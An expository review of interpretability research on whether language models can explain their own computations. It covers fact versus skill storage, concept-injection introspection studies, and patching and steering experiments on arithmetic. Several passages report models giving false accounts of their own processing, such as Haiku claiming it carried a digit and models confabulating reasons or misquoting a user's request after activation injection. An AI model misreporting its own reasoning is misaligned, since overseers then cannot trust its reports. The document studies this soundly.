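The attention parts learned the new search better than the MLP layers did, while the MLP layers were better at storing new sequences. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, and the control for size shows that the number of weights does not explain it.

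The last column shows how accurately the model predicts each token when it always sees the correct preceding text. When it had to write a whole search by itself, its accuracy fell to zero after it learned new sequences, whichever part the researchers had trained, because one wrong token makes the whole list wrong.

How well a part of the model learns something doesn't predict how much the model forgets when that part changes. The two attention parts learned the new search equally well, but training the values and outputs made the model lose about four-fifths of the old sequences, while training the queries and keys made it lose less than half. The values and outputs also store sequences less well than the MLP layers do, yet changing them did more harm to stored sequences. Peng and colleagues suggest that the values and outputs help the model reach what the MLP layers store. If so, the old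 sequences may still be in the MLP layers even when the model can no longer retrieve them.

If the forgetting was a loss of access to stored information, a little practice on old sequences should restore that access. When the researchers mixed 1% of the old sequences into the search training, the model kept 75.52% of its stored information after changes to the values and outputs, compared with 19% without the practice. With the same practice, it kept 56.34% after changes to the MLP layers. Because so little practice largely undid the forgetting, the model had probably lost access to the information.

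### Resetting one part and retraining

Peng and colleagues also tried to locate the original abilities. Removing a part doesn't help, because removing any one part destroys both abilities. The team therefore reset one part to random weights, retrained the whole network, and measured how much came back.

For breadth-first search, every version of the model eventually recovered, so the useful measure was speed. The model recovered fastest after a reset of the MLP layers, more slowly after a reset of the attention values and outputs, more slowly still after the queries and keys, and slowest after all of attention. This suggests that most of the search skill was in attention.

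To test memory, the researchers took a network that had learned only random sequences, reset parts of it, and retrained it on a tenth of the sequences. They then tested it on the other nine-tenths. Nobody can work out one random sequence from others, so anything the model recovered must have survived in the parts they had not reset.

With a set of sequences small enough for the queries and keys alone to store, the model recovered 42.45% of the untrained information after the queries and keys were reset, 35.39% after the values and outputs were reset, and none after the MLP layers were reset. So the model had stored the sequences in the MLP layers even though other parts had room for them. With the largest set, it recovered 0.26% after the MLP layers were reset, which suggests that some of the overflow had gone into attention.

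The evidence for separate storage and access is strongest with the small set. With a set about the right size for the MLP layers, the model recovered very little whichever part the researchers reset, only 2.91% after they reset the queries and keys and 4.89% after they reset the values and outputs. Peng and colleagues think that access to a larger memory is harder to rebuild from a few examples. That is plausible, but these figures alone don't show whether the memory is gone or the model just can't reach it.

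### The same test on a pretrained model

They repeated the one-part-at-a-time training on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from 2024 with about half a billion weights. They chose a weak model to leave room for improvement. The procedural tasks were predicting the output of a short program, turning a conversation into a software command, and answering from a passage even when the passage contradicted what the model knew. The declarative task was learning nearly 15,000 answers to factual questions.

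On program output, training the queries and keys gave 29.4% accuracy and training the values and outputs gave 29.2%, compared with 21.1% for the MLP layers. The other two procedural tasks showed gaps of 11 to 14 percentage points in the same direction. For facts, the order reversed by a much wider margin. The model learned 92.2% of the new answers when the MLP layers were trained, compared with 46.5% for all of attention, 30.0% for the values and outputs, and 1.0% for the queries and keys. The MLP layers hold most of this model's weights, which may explain part of the difference.

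The pattern of forgetting also carried over from the artificial task, except that the MLP layers now did the most harm instead of the values and outputs. After learning to predict program output, the model still answered 67.2% of the factual questions it had known if it had learned through its queries and keys, 33.0% if through its values and outputs, and 6.8% if through its MLP layers. Peng and colleagues suspect that realistic tasks use some factual knowledge and so refresh the model's access to it. Training on facts through the MLP layers left most of the skills intact, apart from answering questions from a passage, where the newly learned facts may compete with what the passage says.

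### What these experiments say about explaining and doing

This is good evidence that a transformer's parts specialise, so it is too strong to say flatly that a model has no separate systems. But the specialisation is partial, since every part could learn either kind of task. On the search task, the full MLP layers came within one percentage point of the attention parts. The values and outputs stored only 12% to 15% fewer bits per weight than equal-sized shares of the MLP layers.

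The comparison with patients is also looser than the term "double dissociation" suggests. A patient's damaged region works badly or not at all, whereas the frozen parts in these experiments kept working but stopped learning. When the researchers removed a part, both abilities failed, so they found no dissociation.

For explain-execute gaps, the bigger problem is what "declarative" means in these tests. In the artificial task it means stored strings of random tokens, and in the Qwen test it means answers to factual questions. Neither test checked whether the model could explain how it searches a graph or predicts a program's output. The procedural task is also an odd match for an amnesic patient's skill, which is hard to describe, because the model writes down every step.

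So the result doesn't show that models store the ability to explain a procedure separately from the ability to carry it out, and it can't be used to defend Zhang's claim that the two use separate pathways. Reciting an explanation might depend mainly on the MLP layers, since it seems more like recalling the stored sequences. An important part of carrying out a procedure can happen there too, as Claude 3.5 Haiku looks up the final digit of a sum in its MLP layers. Peng and colleagues' method could help answer the question if researchers applied it to a model that had learned both to state a procedure and to carry it out.

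### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Another possible division is between language and thought. Some neuroscientists think that a network of brain regions responds to language and little else, and that reasoning and mathematics use other regions. A similar division in a model might explain how it can describe a calculation fluently and still get the calculation wrong.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*) looked for such a division in five models. They used five "formal" tasks, which test whether language has the right form, and five "functional" tasks, which need abilities like reasoning or knowledge of the world. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that can do it without the rest of the model.

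To check a circuit, researchers first run the model on a text such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by the plural verb "are". They then run it on "The key on the cabinet" and save the activations. Finally, they run the first text again, replacing all activations outside the circuit with the saved ones. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is enough to do the task.

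Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways and got different results. They first measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as expected if the two kinds are separate. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little, so the researchers found no single language network like the one proposed for the brain. They then tested whether the circuit for one task could do another, and here they did find a division. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

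The second measure is probably more relevant here, because it concerns what the components can do, not just which ones they are. Two circuits that share few connections may still share the most important ones. Even so, this division differs from the one between facts and skills. It counts both world knowledge and formal reasoning as functional abilities, so knowing the rule for comparing decimals and applying it would fall on the same side. The result makes it plausible that a model's grammar holds up when its reasoning fails, but most incorrect explanations are grammatical anyway.

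### Two ways of learning in one network

Psychologists have also inferred from how people learn that humans have two learning systems. People pick up a simple rule from a few examples and learn it better when related examples are grouped. When no simple rule exists, they learn slowly and do better when the examples are shuffled. The usual explanation is that a rule-based system handles the first case and a procedural system handles the second.

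Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced both effects in a single transformer. In one test, the model learned to sort items that varied in two features, such as lines of different length and slope, into two categories. The category depended on only one feature in the rule-like version and on both at once in the other.

A transformer that learned only by changing its weights did better with shuffled examples in both versions, because when all the examples of one category came first, learning the second category overwrote the first. The researchers then trained a transformer on many rule-like sorting tasks until it could learn a new one from examples in its input, with its weights frozen. This kind of learning takes place in the activations and relies on attention. When the network could learn in both ways, it did better with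 examples grouped by category on rule-like tasks and with shuffled examples on the others.

The two kinds of learning also interact. When the network can work out the rule from its input, it makes few errors, and because errors drive the changes to its weights, the weights change little. Learning is then fast and flexible but fades once the examples are no longer in the input. Russin and colleagues point to a similar trade-off in people, who retain less of what they learn when they can hold it in working memory while learning it.

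The network's training tasks had blocked examples, so its preference for blocks was partly taught. Still, the experiment shows that two patterns of learning don't require two separate networks. It also identifies a division in a transformer between weights, which last, and activations, which don't, but facts and skills are found on both sides. A language model's weights hold both the capital of France and the ability to add, and its input can supply both a new fact and a new rule.

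### Agents that do have separate stores

Some AI agents keep facts and skills in different places because engineers built them that way. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and distinguishes memory outside the model, such as text files and databases, from memory in its weights or activations. People can inspect, correct and delete what is in a file much more easily than what is in the weights. Han and colleagues use the psychologists' terms only as a vocabulary for design, and warn that the records an agent retrieves are engineered and not recollections in the human sense.

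One clear example is the agent system in *TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). As the agent works, a language model writes rules and sorts them into two banks. Facts describe the environment, for example that a closed container hides its contents until someone opens it. Tips describe what to do under stated conditions, for example to keep searching after placing the first object when the task needs several. The model sorts each rule by whether it is about the environment or the agent, and whether breaking it would make the task fail or only slow it down. Unclear cases become tips, so that guesses aren't stored as facts. The system retires a rule when it leads to a failure. If two retired rules contradict each other, the system looks for the missing condition that would determine when each is right.

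Pei and colleagues also show that an agent's avoidable losses divide exactly into two amounts:

R(F, π) − R\* = [R(F, π) − R(F, π\*)] + [R(F, π\*) − R\*]

R(F, π) is the average loss of an agent with facts F and procedures π. R(F, π\*) is the loss with the same facts and the best possible procedures, and R\* is the lowest loss possible for an agent that always knows the true conditions. Suppose these are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. The agent then loses 0.10 through poor procedures and 0.15 through poor facts. These two losses add up to R(F, π) − R\* for any agent, because R(F, π\*) cancels. The same would be true of a model that kept everything in one set of weights, so being able to separate the two kinds of error is no evidence that facts and procedures are stored separately.

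Pei and colleagues cite Squire's work as an inspiration, but they say they don't claim that the language model itself has this division. Their agent's two banks are separate in that an engineer could delete one without changing the other.

But both banks consist of written sentences, so by the psychologists' definition the tips are declarative too. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* describes another declarative store, a graph of goals and the steps each one requires, which a language model built from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files for the game Minecraft. An agent that looks up such a procedure still has to carry it out with the abilities in its weights.

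## Can an explanation draw on the computation that produced the answer?

Wherever a model stores its ability to add, a correct description of how it did a particular sum is luck or comes from general knowledge about such sums, unless the passes that write the description have access to information about the pass that did the sum. The information they can access depends on when they run. Haiku explained its answer afterwards in the same conversation, but a model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, or a user can ask for the explanation in a new conversation.

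### What the explaining passes can reach

An explanation that follows the answer in the same conversation has the most to go on. Its passes have the whole text, and attention lets them read the key-value cache for every earlier position. Suppose the network has L layers, and h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations that leave layer ℓ at text position t. Attention in layer ℓ computes a key and a value for that position from what the layer below passed up:

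key(ℓ, t) = K(ℓ) · h(ℓ − 1, t)

value(ℓ, t) = V(ℓ) · h(ℓ − 1, t)

Each layer ℓ uses fixed matrices K(ℓ) and V(ℓ) to compute keys and values from the output of the layer below. Later positions read these keys and values in the same layer, so a layer can use past activations only from the layers below it, a limit that *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) tried to remove. No layer sits above the last layer, L, so no key or value contains its output, h(L, t). Later passes get that output only as the token it leads to, which enters the bottom of the network at the next position. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), this is the only way for information to get from a higher layer back down to a lower one.

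A token carries little information about the computation that produced it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the activations behind it are a list of thousands of numbers. The token "95" is the same whether the model was sure of it or nearly wrote 94. The passes that write the explanation can still read what went into the last layer when the model produced the answer, but only from within their own last layer, where they have almost no processing left to turn it into words.

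Results computed in other late layers have a milder form of the same problem. In a 40-layer network, a later pass can read a result that first appears in layer 30 only from layer 31 on, which leaves ten layers to use it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers* cites an experiment on two-step questions in which some models computed the intermediate answer too late to finish the second step. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures. In the longer sum that Opus 4.5 worked out, the total appeared only in the final layers, so the intermediate results should be easier for a later pass to read than the last step.

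The model could also redo the sum while generating the explanation instead of drawing on the cache, since it still has the question and the same weights. It would then have to report on a computation while carrying it out, which is no easier.

In a new conversation, the model has neither the earlier activations nor the earlier text. If the user pastes in the old conversation exactly, the same weights will compute the same activations again, so the model recovers nearly everything it had. If the user pastes in only the question and the answer, the model reads them as it would read anyone else's. If the user pastes in nothing, the model has only its weights, which may hold general facts about how it behaves. Plunkett and colleagues tested models this way when they asked in separate conversations how heavily the models weighed floor area or ceiling height. Singh and colleagues consider the separation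 a strength, because the models could not work out their preferences by rereading their own choices. But the reports therefore describe a lasting trait and not the processing behind any one choice. A model asked in a new conversation how it got 95 yesterday can at best describe how it usually adds.

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it has no finished computation of the answer to draw on. Instead, the computation that produces the answer can draw on the reasoning, through both the text and the associated activations. Such an explanation can be accurate because the model acted on it.

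### A record that the amnesic patient lacks

In one way, models resemble H.M., who learned mirror drawing but had no memory of practising it. Training is the closest thing a model has to practice, and Haiku cannot look up the sums it learned addition from.

The resemblance between Haiku and the patients is limited to the single performance. When E.P. and G.P. picked the correct objects, they had no record of the trials that had made those objects look right. When Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, the cached results of the sum were available to every pass that produced the sentence. So a missing record can't explain Haiku's false account, as it explains the patients' silence. Haiku may have failed to use the cached results, or they may have lacked what an explanation needs. We have to ask whether later passes read these results, and what information they get from them.

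### Planting a thought and asking about it

Checking a model's report against its activations is hard because researchers seldom know what the activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by adding a known concept to the activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The result was a list of numbers that represented the concept. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the list to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

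At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own text. The same injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so they had not simply made it more likely to say yes.

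In most of the other trials, the model denied noticing anything, but the injected concept still shaped some of its denials. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In these trials, Lindsey kept the injection on while the model answered, so they do not test whether a model can look back. Another experiment in the same study does. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in the reply with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not have this effect. So to judge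 whether it had meant the word, the model relied on activations from before the word appeared, which a later pass can reach only through attention.

After accepting "bread" as intended, the model made up a reason for having thought of bread, when in fact Lindsey had put it there. This is confabulation in the ordinary human sense. Lindsey also allows for a more modest reading, in which the injection may have made "bread" look like a natural response to the sentence, and the model may have judged how well the word fitted without retrieving anything like an earlier intention.

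### When the injection has stopped

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the software built the cache for a first exchange with fixed wording, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. The text was the same whether or not they had injected a concept, so the model could detect the injection only from the cached keys and values.

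With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a passage that explained how the cache carries earlier activations forward and quoted the summary of Lindsey's study, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Averaged over sixteen versions of the prompt, injecting real concepts raised the probability by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 points for random numbers of the same size. Responses to factual questions with an obvious answer barely changed.

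They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. The model answered with a number from a list that they reshuffled each time, so a mere urge to say "music" could not produce the right answer. They measured in bits how much the model's choice revealed about the true concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66. With that prompt, the model picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and never recognised cats or bread. The researchers used the logit lens to read this result from the layers just before the output. The probability of "yes" followed a similar course. It began to rise around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layer 60 and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Much of what the model could have reported about the injection did not reach its answer.

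The results vary a lot with the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the passage about the cache cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then almost always answered yes. Qwen also did about as well when the prompt wrongly told it that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it could detect that something had changed but probably not how.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, traced how such information travels. They showed three open models ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the injected token or "none". They took the answer from the probabilities of the first token the model would write, so the model could not have inferred it from text it had already written. The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among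 the ten. They also gave false alarms, and one model named a position in more than a third of the trials without an injection.

An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In each model, one or two heads in a later layer played a large part in selecting the position the model reported. They read from the token right after the injected one, presumably because that token had already picked up the change. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position, that position became the most common answer, though less clearly in one of the models. In this case, the report depends on what attention retrieves from an earlier position.

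### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

A model that detects a change in its computation but can't identify it can't explain much about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had a rough idea of the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected word, but it seems to have fallen back on a typical noun.

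The timing fits this too, since the wrong guesses came about twelve words into the reply and the right ones often came much later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept less often, at least when they had injected it in the later layers. They conclude that a model detects an irregularity, and that the injection, while it lasts, pushes the model's writing towards the concept until the model names it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice something real about themselves and then guess what it was.

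Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their model could often pick the injected concept from nine options with the injection off. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that an injection's effects persist in the cache, and the model need not recognise them as anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Choosing from a list is also easier than naming something unprompted, as it was for the model that worked without its J-space.

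Detecting an injected concept and naming it seem to use different parts of the network. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Gemma3-27B, using features like those used to trace Haiku's sum. They found a group of features, which they call gates, that push the model to answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many other features, each of which contributes a little evidence that something is unusual, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But if they made the model begin its reply by saying that it had detected a thought, it could still name the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset.

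Macar and colleagues also looked at where the ability comes from. Before any training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Another open model could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, not after training on example answers alone. In Gemma, removing the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one small trained list of numbers raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without any false alarms.

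A model's ordinary answers can badly understate the information available in its later layers. This fits the training-signal account, according to which a model reports what it has learned to report. On that account, a model that has learned to say it has no inner thoughts would also deny having a planted one.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that injection affects models' reports but doubt that the models are introspecting. For them, introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not supply. It also requires second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

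They add the second requirement because everything a transformer does uses its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its own activations, but this isn't normally called introspection. A circuit could also make "my activations were altered" more likely whenever the activations are unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the model's internal state, but the circuit would need no concept of altered activations, just as a smoke alarm needs no concept of fire.

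Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model, show the model some of the labeled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. The model does fairly well, but a simple classifier that saw only the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well, so the model may not be reading its own activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label. The second kind of experiment tests whether a model can predict if it will side with its own knowledge or with a false statement in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two names, such as France and Rome, predicted this as well as the model did. The model therefore didn't need privileged access for either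 task.

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access because it leaves the text unchanged. But "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct report could mean either. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up in every reply. A model that detects tampering with its activations should not report an injection in this condition.

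When the models could choose only between an injection and nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting some injections with very few false alarms. But they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections too. Gemma-3-27B gave no false alarms on ordinary trials but reported an injection in 10.9% of real injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. Even when "prompt manipulation" was offered as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell injections from gaslight trials. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time. In nearly every trial of every kind, Qwen2.5-72B answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports track irregularity in general, and that the evidence so far does not establish that models monitor their own states.

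The objection is convincing against strong claims of self-monitoring, but the gaslight results are less decisive than they look. The prompt states the manipulation in plain words, so a model can classify those trials correctly without access to its activations, and one that gets them wrong may just be bad at the task. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a prompt changes activations too, so the model may detect a real change and mistake its source. Llama's answers also reflected the difference, since with the same wording it called only 17.3% of the gaslight trials injections. Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count noticing an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on that change and does more than translate it directly into words.

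Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack introspection. They also say that a model that told all three conditions apart in their test would still not have met their second requirement.

For explain-execute gaps, that requirement matters less than it does in a debate about introspection. A fuel gauge represents nothing about itself, but it is useful because its reading depends on the fuel. Haiku's explanation would likewise have been good enough if it had depended on the circuit. Lederman and Mahowald's finding is a bigger problem, because a model that detects only irregularities will have nothing to report about an ordinary sum like 36+59.

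### From a planted concept to a method

All of these experiments concern a single concept, usually a noun, that researchers injected fairly strongly into the activations. Reporting a method requires more than naming a concept. To describe how it added the numbers, Haiku would have to say that it had an estimate near 92 and a final digit of 5, and that it combined them. Lindsey's experiments make it plausible that later passes can sometimes detect an item such as the 92 if it is prominent enough, but none of them shows a model reporting how one item led to another.

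The cache may also be a poor source for this. It holds the results the layers produced, but the operations that turned one result into the next are in the weights, which a pass uses but never reads as data. A later pass would have to reconstruct the method from those results, as a teacher does with a page of uncommented rough working. Some results would make this easier. For example, the feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 would by itself reveal a good deal about the method, if enough of its effect survives in the keys and values of later layers. Researchers could look for it there, but the studies of injection did not examine calculations.

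A model may fail to report information even when that information reaches the right place. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, however they asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. So Haiku could have had the relevant information all along, even though it falsely said it carried the 1.

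A correct answer also does not show that a model consulted its activations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models an injection can push every answer towards "yes", even to whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, a model's explanation may be correct only because the usual human account happens to be true of the model. Training models on true explanations helps them report what their answers depend on, but in Karvonen and colleagues' test a model trained on another model's behaviour did just as well as one trained on its own.

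### Writing the steps first

When a model writes its reasoning before the answer, stating a step can be part of carrying it out. The last layer's result at each step, which earlier layers couldn't otherwise use, becomes text that the model reads as input, and the next pass can use all its layers to build on it. This is probably why Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly only when it wrote out the steps.

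But a model doesn't have to use what it has written. The pass that writes the answer can also read the question directly and reach the total by some other route, and the written steps can be false. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an extreme case in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Researchers changed a model's activations while it generated its reasoning, without changing the prompt. The model then wrote a coherent haiku on the injected topic and, when it quoted the request back, misreported which topic the user had asked for. Ordinary steering did not have this effect, because the model mostly repeated itself at the strength needed to override the topic.

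The request was still in the conversation, where the model's attention could read it. The model's reasoning was therefore wrong about something any outside reader could have checked, a simpler matter than how the model had reached its answer. The researchers forced this error, so it doesn't show how often written reasoning goes wrong by itself. They leave open whether larger models trained in introspection would notice the change.

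## What looking inside a model can settle that tests on people cannot

Anyone who calls a self-explanation false needs another source of information about what happened. For people, that information comes from brain scans, response times and patients with brain damage. Researchers studying a model can look inside the network, change one part of it and run it again.

### Evidence from patients, scans and response times

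Patients with brain damage give the strongest evidence that a skill depends on a part of the brain, because psychologists can see which abilities the damage removes. But the damage usually comes from illness or accident, so psychologists can't choose its location, and it rarely stops at the border of the region they want to study. They also usually meet the patient afterwards, when the rest of the brain may have adapted. Even with H.M., whose damage came from surgery, nobody could restore the tissue and repeat the test.

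Brain scans work on healthy people, but the most common kind measures blood oxygen, which lags several seconds behind the neurons, and each point in the image covers a great many neurons. A scan shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Response times are also indirect evidence. People tend to take longer over sums with a carry, which suggests that carrying is an extra step, but they may just find those sums harder to recall. Magnetic stimulation is closer to a controlled experiment because it briefly disturbs a patch of cortex in a healthy volunteer. However, the patch still holds millions of neurons, and the method does not directly reach deep structures such as the hippocampus.

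A model with the same weights and input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding. Researchers can run it twice, change one component in the second run, and attribute any difference to that change. Beckmann and Queloz point out that nobody can manipulate the brains of humans or other animals so precisely (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

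### Removal, patching and steering on one question

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used the three common kinds of intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to study how it answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle, although it represents the months as points on one.

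Removal means switching a component off. The researchers found 28 neurons in the MLP layer at depth 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that seemed to compute the sum. They set the output of these neurons to zero, a more selective change than any stroke causes. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead kept these 28 and zeroed all the others in the layer, accuracy was still 86%, so the drop did not come merely from zeroing neurons.

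Patching means copying activations from one run into another. The researchers ran the sum "6+8=", saved the part of the activations that carried the total, and put it into a run on an unrelated question about months. The model then tended to answer February. A patch in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model write 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because questions about months never need a hundreds digit. The patches preserved the difference between 9 and 21, which Llama would have lost if it had moved round a circle of twelve months, since both mean September.

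Patching also showed where some errors arose. On months questions that Llama got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the patch still produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month, which the researchers could not have learned from its wrong answers alone.

Steering means pushing activations in a chosen direction. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work by the company behind it, Llama represents a number as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at this angle:

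angle = 360° × n / T

On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7 and 17 both sit at 252°, because this circle records only the final digit. Feucht and colleagues found the circles using ordinary sums, then rotated them while the model answered questions about months. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so rotating every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Across their questions, the answers did move towards the intended month. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The result shows that the model can respond to the circles, but not how much it relies on them at their usual size.

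Llama was also surprisingly bad at explicit remainder arithmetic, such as 14 modulo 12, although it could usually name the right month. The interventions suggest that Llama adds, then maps the total to a month. That mapping may not involve calculating a remainder, which would explain the difference. From behaviour alone, one might instead compare Llama to the amnesic patients whose learning did not carry over to a new form of the task. Feucht and colleagues did not study the mapping step, and they warn that other models may work differently.

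### What an attribution graph leaves out

Researchers use interventions to test hypotheses they already have. Attribution graphs supply those hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues used these diagrams to find Haiku's circuit for 36+59. But the graphs worked on only about a quarter of prompts, and they describe the imitation network (the "replacement model"), not Haiku itself. Anthropic's companion methods paper, on its Transformer Circuits Thread, gives examples of what can go wrong.

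The replacement model imitates only the MLP layers and takes the attention patterns as given. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in attention.

Other parts of the calculation, which the replacement model fails to reproduce, end up in "error nodes". When a user asked for malware in scrambled letters, almost every node on the request was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. For instance, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer.

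The researchers made the same change in the imitation and the original to see how far the two drift apart. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The mismatches grew with each later layer.

This is why Lindsey and colleagues test their graphs on the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku outputs "Austin", and the graph passes through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Haiku output "Sacramento". Some of these tests are less informative than others, because the technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give the most weight to the model's final output.

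### Different accounts of how models add

The method researchers use affects what they find, even when it works. Haiku's graph contains something like an addition table, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe rotating helices. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead argue that models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". Two of their four models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, also appear in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

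One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226−68, and makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because several neurons make that number more likely. About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these to a recognisable rule. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that most activated a neuron and those that fit the rule, so a matched neuron may do other things as well.

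Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account by calculating the inputs that the important neurons in GPT-J should receive if the model used helices, then patching those inputs in. This gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. The helix also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and they say the clock method may be one of several that work together.

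*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier studies into algorithmic and heuristic accounts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers another account, with separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and notes that carries cause problems for digit-by-digit computation.

Some of these descriptions may be compatible. In a review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that replacement models can "shatter" geometric structure. These models are trained to preserve information, not shape, so they may represent a circular arrangement of final digits as separate features for numbers ending in 5, numbers ending in 6 and so on. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

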